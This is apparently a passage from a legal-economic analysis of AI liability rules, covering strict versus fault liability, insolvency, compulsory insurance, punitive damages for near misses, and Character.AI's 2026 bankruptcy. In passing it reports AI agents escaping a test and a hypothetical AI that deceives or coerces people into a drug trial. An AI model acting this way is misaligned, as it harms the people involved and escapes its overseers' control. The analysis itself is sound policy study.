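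Strict liability works as described only if the developer expects to pay for the whole loss. Suppose half the victims cannot prove which company's model harmed them. The developer's expected cost is then 25 if it spends nothing, 22.5 if it spends 10 and 25 if it spends 20, so it spends 10. Under a perfectly applied fault rule, it would still spend 20, because that frees it from all liability. A developer without enough assets to pay full damages may similarly cut its precautions. A legislature that chooses strict liability therefore has a particularly strong reason to make causation easier to prove.

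Joint liability can have the same effect, even though the victim recovers the full loss. If a developer pays the victim and then recovers half from the deployer, it bears half the loss, so it would again spend only 10. The two companies could avoid this by agreeing that the developer will spend 20 and the deployer will pay part of the cost. A developer could realistically make such an agreement with a bank, but not with a clinic that has downloaded the model's weights without telling anyone.

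A court could instead divide the loss according to how careless each company had been. A developer that cut spending on safety would then bear more of the loss, but the court would have to examine each company's precautions, which strict liability was supposed to avoid. Russian law already requires this kind of inquiry when the holders of two colliding cars divide a pedestrian's loss between them.

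Someone must also bear the loss when both companies were careful. Economists call this residual liability, and *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) treats its allocation as a way to influence both care and activity. A developer that bears the remaining 10 has a reason to release fewer models, while deployers that bear it have a reason to use the model less. If they split it, each has a weaker reason to cut back. Shavell proved a similar result for injurers and victims: no liability rule based on their care and the harm done can lead both to the right activity level, because each would have to bear the entire loss for that to happen.

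The French division of custody between structure and behaviour is meant to make the party that could have prevented an accident pay for it. If courts could tell a flaw in the model from a mistake in its use, each company would bear the full cost of the accidents within its control, which would give it more reason to prevent them than paying half the cost of every accident. If courts could only guess, each company would expect to pay for about half of all accidents, and the developer would again spend 10. Both companies would also have good reason to spend money on experts who could blame the other company.

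Liability limited to catastrophes can lead a developer to spend more on staying below the threshold than the reduction in harm is worth. The ARCH Act applies to property damage above $1 billion, so the $1,000 million accident in the example would fall just outside it. Suppose a developer that has spent $20 million on safety faces a 1% chance of causing $1,100 million in damage. Its expected liability under the Act is $11 million. If it could limit the damage to $900 million, negligence would apply and, as a careful developer, it would owe nothing. It would be willing to spend another $8 million to do this, although expected harm would fall by only $2 million. Below the threshold, it would have no similar reason to look for precautions that courts cannot check.

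The Future of Life Institute defends the bill partly by arguing that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. The same argument supports strict liability below the threshold too. A better argument for the threshold is that it leaves most everyday answers under fault liability, which gives developers less reason to make their models refuse to answer.

### When prices and contracts pass liability back

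Even where only the holder is liable, as in Russia, a developer that sells copies of its model may invest in safety if its customers will pay for it. Suppose a developer sells its weights to 100 similar businesses, which share the expected harm in the example equally. Each business faces expected liability of $500,000 if the developer spends nothing on safety, and $100,000 if it spends $20 million. The developer must charge each business $200,000 more to recover that spending. A business that understands the risk will pay, because its expected liability falls by $400,000. The developer then takes the right precautions even though no victim could successfully sue it.

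If a developer is not liable for harm, its spending on safety depends on how much its customers know about the risk. Shavell's example is restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the cheap and dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more, and standards stay low. A bank may be able to test several models before choosing one, but a clinic probably cannot tell which of two models is more likely to miss a rare disease, so it may buy the cheaper one.

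A customer, such as a clinic, that knows it cannot judge the risk may ask the developer for a guarantee. If the developer promises to reimburse the clinic for damages caused by errors in the original weights, it has in effect accepted strict liability by contract. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to obtain such a promise. When the weights are free, there is no price to raise and usually no one to negotiate with, so the clinic's liability gives the developer little reason to spend anything on safety.

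Contracts also pass on only the costs that the law imposes on one of the parties. If the developer and deployer are liable only for fault and both have been careful, the injured patient bears the loss, and the companies don't need to mention it in their agreement. In the test-escape case there was no sale, so the cost could not be passed on through one.

When the developer is liable, it passes the cost of accidents on to customers through higher prices. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers raise their fares to cover the pedestrians they injure, and people take fewer taxis. Weil expects AI customers to accept higher prices as long as the benefits exceed the risks. But if the developer raises every price equally, a solicitor who summarises leases pays as much towards accidents as a company that lets an AI agent manage a chemical plant, so the solicitor may use the model too little and the chemical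 company too much.

A developer can correct this by charging more for dangerous uses or by requiring risky customers to reimburse it for damages. The ARCH Act forbids the second method. The ban protects small deployers, but it also stops a developer from shifting the cost to a large company that knows far more about the dangers of its own plant.

In the chatbot case the customer is also the victim. Under strict liability, it normally doesn't matter whether customers understand a risk, because the price includes the expected damages and they are compensated if harmed. Shavell makes an exception for losses that money cannot repair. Someone who underestimates the risk to her life will use the chatbot too much even if her family would receive full damages.

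### Which kinds of safety work the rules reward

Under a fault rule, a developer does best to spend money on precautions it can later show to a judge, such as standard tests, written policies and filters that match its competitors'. These may be valuable, but Weil argues that established best practice may not be enough while the underlying safety problems remain unsolved. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer a familiar precaution to an unfamiliar one that works better.

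*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to supervision by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This would work like a fault rule whose standard an inspector checks in advance. An inspector could look at things a court might never see, including research on making models follow human intentions (alignment) and stay within limits (control). Certified developers would spend whatever the inspectors demanded, whether that was 10 or 20. In the misuse case the hospital would bear the remaining harm either way, so the release worth 25 would go ahead even if nobody else gained from it.

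Strict liability encourages safety research only as far as the research reduces a developer's own damages. Suppose a project costs 30 and would save each of five developers 12. They would save 60 together, but none would pay for it alone if the others could use the results for free. Weil accepts that liability cannot solve this problem and suggests prizes and public funding. Research subsidies also avoid the difficulty with refusals, because they are meant to produce knowledge, whatever the model later answers.

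Monitoring and access limits, such as offering hacking tools only to vetted customers, reduce a developer's liability most directly when it hosts the model and pays for misuse. Under fault liability, a developer will use these measures mainly to the extent that courts expect it to. Russian and French law weaken the incentive to use them, because a developer may escape liability by publishing the model's weights. In the example, hosting costs the developer 30, while publishing might cost it only the lost sales.

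Fault and strict liability differ most on one precaution, delaying a model's release. Suppose that waiting six months would cost the developer 4 in lost profit, and that better safeguards would by then reduce the remaining expected harm from 10 to 4. A strictly liable developer waits, because it loses 4 in profit but avoids 6 in liability. A developer liable only for fault releases the model now, unless it expects a court to call that careless. Waiting is better for society if it costs other people less than the difference of 2. If hospitals need the model now to repair their own software, the delay could easily cost them more than 2, and strict liability would then make the developer wait too long.

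## Insolvency, insurance and the record of other industries

A developer that owes more in damages than it owns is judgment-proof. It can lose only what it owns, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines how this limit changes people's decisions about risk. It weakens deterrence under strict liability, which relies on the threat of paying for the whole harm. Fault liability can deter better, but only if victims can usually prove carelessness.

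### A developer with assets of 500

Suppose again that a release might cause one accident costing $1,000 million. The chance of an accident is 5% if the developer spends nothing on safety, 2.5% if it spends $10 million and 1% if it spends $20 million, which is the best amount for society. This time the developer has $500 million in assets and no insurance.

Under strict liability, the developer can lose only half of the 1,000, so it spends 10, as it did when half the victims could not prove which model harmed them. Its total expected cost is then 22.5. Spending another 10 would reduce expected harm by 15 but save the developer only 7.5 in expected losses. Under a perfectly applied fault rule, it still spends 20 to avoid all liability.

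If victims can prove only half of all lapses, the fault rule does much worse. The developer's total cost is then 12.5 if it spends nothing, 16.25 if it spends 10, and still 20 if it is careful. It therefore spends nothing, whereas under strict liability it would still spend 10.

The table shows how much the developer would spend on safety, depending on the assets it holds. As before, a careful developer fails to prove its care one time in ten under the reversed burden of proof.

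| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Fault, every lapse provable | Fault, half of lapses provable | Reversed burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better rule therefore depends on how often victims can prove a lapse, as well as on the developer's wealth. With assets of 500, fault liability leads to more care only if victims can prove more than 80% of lapses. If the developer could pay in full, proof of 40% of lapses would be enough to make it spend 20 on care. Reversing the burden of proof works well with assets of 500 because it still rewards care but doesn't require victims to prove a lapse. With assets of 300, every rule fails, since a developer that spends nothing on care expects to lose only 15.

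The advantage of fault liability also depends on how courts treat causation. If a careless developer pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, spending 10 on care brings its total cost to 17.5, less than the 20 it would spend on proper care. It therefore spends 10, as it would under strict liability.

Economists have found other exceptions. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions require money rather than effort. AI safety mostly requires money. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those whom victims never sue, and find that negligence may perform worse than strict liability, as well as it, or better.

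Insolvency also makes strict liability less effective at limiting the number of releases. Strict liability stopped the release worth 25 when the developer could pay in full. A developer with assets of 500 faces a cost of only 22.5, so it goes ahead. It also spends only 10 on safety, which brings the cost to society to 35.

### Betting the company

Ramakrishnan considers this problem a reason not to impose strict liability for catastrophes. He imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release, because doing so might persuade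 a jury that it took reasonable care.

He expects the same difference to affect arguments inside the company. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection against bankruptcy. Strict liability removes that argument, and may leave more decisions to executives and programmers who worry less about legal risk.

Another of his examples shows how limited the protection is. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and the developer has assets of $5 billion. It can choose among three safety programmes, which reduce a 2% risk by different amounts:

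| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected loss of the developer's assets | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme, although society would be much better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. This is right about the advanced programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because the developer would then spend $50 million and owe no damages. But no liability rule can make a developer spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, so if the court required the comprehensive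 programme, the developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. A court might therefore get more safety from such a company by requiring only the advanced programme.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A recent bankruptcy shows how little a claim against an AI company may be worth. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI and was the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. The company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) refers to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

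Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The case is therefore weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but it does show that a company can become judgment-proof for reasons unrelated to any accident. The threat of damages then has little effect on its safety spending.

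Injured Character.AI users and their families may recover little from the company. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The company chose two winning bids in an auction in early December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That cash and Disney's payment total $44.7 million, which is less than the debts, and American bankruptcy law generally puts secured creditors and the costs of the case ahead of ordinary claimants.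 Any liability insurance the company carried would add to what claimants can collect.

The new owner may owe claimants nothing. According to a court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows. Claimants would then have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, while the chatbot continued under its new owner. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund registered Smirks and Pangs only on 13 November and owns all of it. That company's ability to pay for future accidents will depend on its capital and insurance.

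The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. In October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address unresolved safety problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two of them later objected to the sale, but The News International reports that their objections concerned users' private conversations, not compensation.

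### What the largest developers could pay

The largest frontier developers have far more money. Ramakrishnan notes that they and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new models. Bot Mutiny summarises Koebler's view that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised cash, while Google and Meta can support AI with advertising revenue. Companies of this size could pay damages for one suicide, one missed diagnosis or an attack on one hospital. In those cases, the risk of insolvency is no reason to prefer fault to strict liability.

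No AI developer could pay for a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. By comparison, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP more than $60 billion, and the company survived. A developer's market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because its shares would probably collapse after its model caused a catastrophe.

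This is a problem for laws such as the ARCH Act that reserve strict liability for catastrophes. A large developer could pay for an accident just above the $1 billion threshold, so strict liability would give it good reason to prevent one. The threat of damages would be a weaker deterrent for much larger accidents, because the developer could pay for only part of the harm.

### Compulsory insurance

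A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover victims' losses that it would never have had to pay for itself. In the example with assets of 500, if the developer spent 20 on safety and insured the whole 1,000 at a fair price of 10, its total cost would be 30. Without insurance, its total cost would be 22.5.

A statute could make insurance a condition of releasing a model, as the CIS Model Law proposes for high-risk AI. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions if insurers can observe them. An insurer that could check the developer's safety spending would charge a premium of 50 if the developer spent nothing, 25 if it spent 10 and 10 if it spent 20. The developer's premium and safety spending would then add up to the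 total cost to society, so it would spend 20, where that total is lowest.

If the insurer cannot tell how careful the developer is, the premium does not depend on safety spending, so the developer spends nothing on safety. The insurer expects this and charges 50. The developer then takes less care than it would under strict liability without insurance, although few developers would release a model at that premium. An insurer can reduce this problem by making the developer bear part of each loss.

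A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns that such requirements can shut out companies that ought to operate. Suppose a small developer with assets of 500 would spend 20 on safety for a release worth 35. The release would benefit society by 5, but a minimum asset requirement of 1,000 would prevent it.

Trout gives another reason for compulsory insurance. The companies that race ahead in AI are likely to be those that most underestimate its dangers, an effect economists call the winner's curse. A possible lawsuit years later may not worry these companies, but a premium is a certain and immediate cost. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a developer would save money by making its risks easier to assess.

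He expects insurers to do much of what regulators do. Insurers can't set premiums from past claims because catastrophes are too rare, so they would have to study how a model might fail and inspect the developer. In the nuclear industry, insurers employ specialist engineers who regularly inspect power plants. A separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's senior executives dismissed by showing its unheeded warnings to the utility's board and the regulator.

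Critics of this kind of private regulation point out that competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that benefits their rivals. Trout answers that catastrophic risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, which removes the competition. This is plausible, but AI is harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. Engineers know a lot about how reactors fail, and plants change slowly. An AI insurer would have to assess new models every few months, using tests that cannot show everything a model might do. If those tests are poor, compulsory insurance may lead to the result Shavell warns about, where premiums barely reflect the developer's care.

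### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurers have also begun to limit their exposure to AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. The next month it reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liability for AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

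Insurers worry most about many losses at once. A fire in one factory has little bearing on the risk of fire in the next, but if thousands of clinics use the same model, one flaw can harm patients in all of them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that causes 10,000 losses at once.

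Exclusions in ordinary business policies affect deployers as well as developers. In the modified-model case, the clinic might have to pay the patient from its own assets. If it could not, a rule that makes the clinic alone liable, such as Article 1079 of the Russian code, would leave the patient with no one else to claim from.

The exclusions also limit what a compulsory insurance law can achieve. If no insurer will cover frontier models, requiring insurance amounts to banning them. The government could provide the cover itself, but unless it judged each developer's precautions as an insurer does, it would be subsidising the risk. Trout suggests that developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities have done. Members would have reason to watch one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But a mutual with only a few members could not spread a very large loss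 widely.

### Punitive damages for near misses

To address harms too large to insure, Weil would make developers pay more for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In one of his examples, an AI system has to recruit people for a risky drug trial. When honest methods fail, it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate these patients, but the same system might have done far more harm if it had been more capable, so Weil would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

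Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 10,000. The expected harm is 10, but a developer with assets of 500 expects to pay only 0.5. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of causing a near miss that costs its victims 50. If the court adds punitive damages of 190 for each near miss, the developer expects to pay another 9.5, which makes up the difference. The developer can still afford the total of 240 for a near miss.

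American judges would have to change two rules to do this. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of 190 on top of 50 is well within that limit, but Weil's proposal would often call for much larger multiples. Hugging Face's losses in July were modest, so if the escape had revealed a real risk of catastrophe, the right award might be thousands of times those losses. A claimant could rely on *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused as well as the actual harm.

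Estimating the award is even harder, because a jury would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was and whether the near miss had the same cause. The remedy also improves safety only if the precautions that prevent near misses prevent catastrophes too. A developer that trained its model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour without removing the underlying fault would escape punitive damages, and the larger risk would remain. Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss, and the developer would then never pay for them. The proposal works best for repeated failures such as test escapes, where an investigator can compare what the agents did with what they could have done.

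### Toxic spills and small firms

There is no direct evidence yet of how strict liability affects frontier developers, but economists have studied its effects on polluters. Many American states have passed laws modelled on Superfund, the federal law that makes polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. Only some of these state laws impose strict liability. Alberini and Austin (2002) used this difference in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* to study accidental releases of pollution. An earlier version (Alberini and Austin 1999) tracked releases in each state from 1987 to 1995.

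Austin and Alberini (2001) found that strict liability made spills less frequent and less severe, but only when their statistical model accounted for states' reasons for adopting it. States with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make it look ineffective in a simple comparison. Because the finding depends on this adjustment, the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests.

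The effect also varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more spills, and the two economists suggest that these firms may have specialised in riskier production. An earlier study, Alberini and Austin's *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found this pattern for acids, ammonia and chlorine. For halogenated solvents, strict liability did not help explain the number of spills. The judgment-proof problem could explain the link between small firms and spills if these firms have too little money to worry about large damages, but they may also differ from large firms in other ways.

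Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins had already found signs that companies move dangerous work to firms with little to lose. In a 1990 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, they compared growth in the number of small corporations across American industries between 1967 and 1980 with workers' exposure to long-term hazards in each industry. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%. Diseases such as cancer can take decades to appear, by which time a small firm may have paid out its profits and closed. Alberini and Austin, however, found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability, so the evidence for the risk is more consistent than the evidence for how it arises.

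This kind of evasion is harder in AI than in chemicals because frontier training is too expensive for most small companies and most AI accidents come to light sooner than an occupational cancer. But a small company can retrain open weights or run a risky service on a larger company's model. A developer could not escape the ARCH Act by setting up a subsidiary to sell the service. An independent start-up would be exempt, however, and if it had few assets, liability for negligence would not restrain it much either.

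### Product liability and innovation

In a 1993 article, also in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied whether liability discourages companies from developing new products by comparing American manufacturers' liability costs with their research and new products. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the sample's average level, liability costs raised research and development spending, relative to company size, by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits a legal rule that penalises unsafe designs.

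This is some evidence against the claim that any increase in liability will hold back AI. The study does not show where the turning point would be for frontier developers, whose potential liabilities are much less certain than those of the manufacturers. Companies may have spent the extra research money on safer products, products less likely to attract lawsuits, or something else. The study also does not compare strict liability with fault, since much of American product liability law depends on whether a safer design was reasonable.

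Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a large negative effect in their 2022 study of medical implants. Vitek, a small American company, made jaw implants using DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, although DuPont had earned almost nothing from the material in each implant. Around the same time, lawsuits over silicone breast implants grew rapidly. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials to implant makers.

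Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after liability risk rose for the suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Patents for the materials showed no significant change, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress passed a statute that protects most of these suppliers from such liability.

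Something similar could happen in AI. Character.AI had cut costs by retraining open-weight models instead of building its own, according to 404 Media's account of a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive. If Character.AI cannot pay injured users, they have a reason to sue the company that published the original weights, as Vitek's patients had a reason to sue DuPont. A developer that expected such suits might stop publishing weights or refuse to serve counselling and medical companies, and its customers would then innovate less.

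The comparison is much weaker for a hosted frontier model. DuPont sold a material with many harmless uses and could not control how Vitek used it, whereas the developer of a hosted model earns money from each use and can change how the model behaves. If the developer charged medical services more to cover the expected harm, some would close, but those might be the ones that cause more harm than good. The 36% fall in patents does not measure how many of the missing implants would have been worth having.

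### What developers find out and disclose

Developers know far more about their models than governments or customers do, so it matters whether liability encourages them to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan fears that it often discourages them. A company can use its tests to show that it took care, but a claimant may use the same tests to help prove that the model caused her injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to test, but regulators could often require them to test their products. American law gives regulators much less power over AI developers.

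To see how the rules differ, suppose a test costs 1 and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw. The flaw would cause expected harm of 30 if left alone, but the developer could repair it for 5. Testing and repairing any flaw it reveals would cost 2 on average and prevent expected harm of 6, so the developer should run the test.

Under fault liability, a developer that does not test may owe nothing if courts do not yet consider the test part of reasonable care, so it saves 2 by skipping the test. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm from the flaw even if it did not know the flaw existed, so it expects to save 4 by testing. This supports strict liability for new dangers, where courts have no established list of tests to require.

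Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would cure the problem, because victims would still have to prove causation. If only a quarter could prove it without the developer's records, the expected cost of not testing would fall from 6 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 it costs to test and repair. He also argues that evidence of wrongdoing would still cost developers money under strict liability as long as juries could award punitive damages. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but they would lose a useful deterrent and Weil's remedy for near misses. That remedy, however, would give developers another reason to keep near misses secret.

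Strict liability may encourage a developer to test its model and repair any flaw it finds, but it gives the developer no reason to publish the result and warn competitors whose models have the same flaw.

Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that fault trials reveal more to the public than strict liability trials. To prove carelessness, a claimant's lawyers have to find out what the company knew, which warnings it ignored and which precautions it rejected, which they have less reason to do under strict liability. The information can damage the company's reputation, which may deter it more than the award does, and can alert regulators. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that lawsuits played an investigative role in American car recalls.

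He accepts that the argument has force but doesn't think it justifies making the victim of an obvious malfunction prove more. It may be wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra cost and uncertainty so that the public can learn about the company. He expects claimants to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. Many of the other suits against OpenAI over suicides and killings already make allegations like those in *Raine*.

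Settlements limit what the public can learn from fault-based suits. *Garcia* ended without a trial, and Character Technologies' bankruptcy makes a public trial of the remaining claims against it less likely. The suits that continue may still bring out internal documents before the parties settle, but companies often insist on confidentiality. Under strict liability, the parties might settle earlier because they would have less to dispute, and the public would then learn less from each case.

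Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough and that a government body or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating the risks properly. If a rule required the test in the example, it would not matter whether the developer gains from ignorance, provided the inspectors knew which test to require. Courts could achieve part of this by presuming causation against a developer that had failed to test or keep records. Under strict liability, the expected cost of not testing would then return to 6, and the developer would again save money by looking for the flaw.
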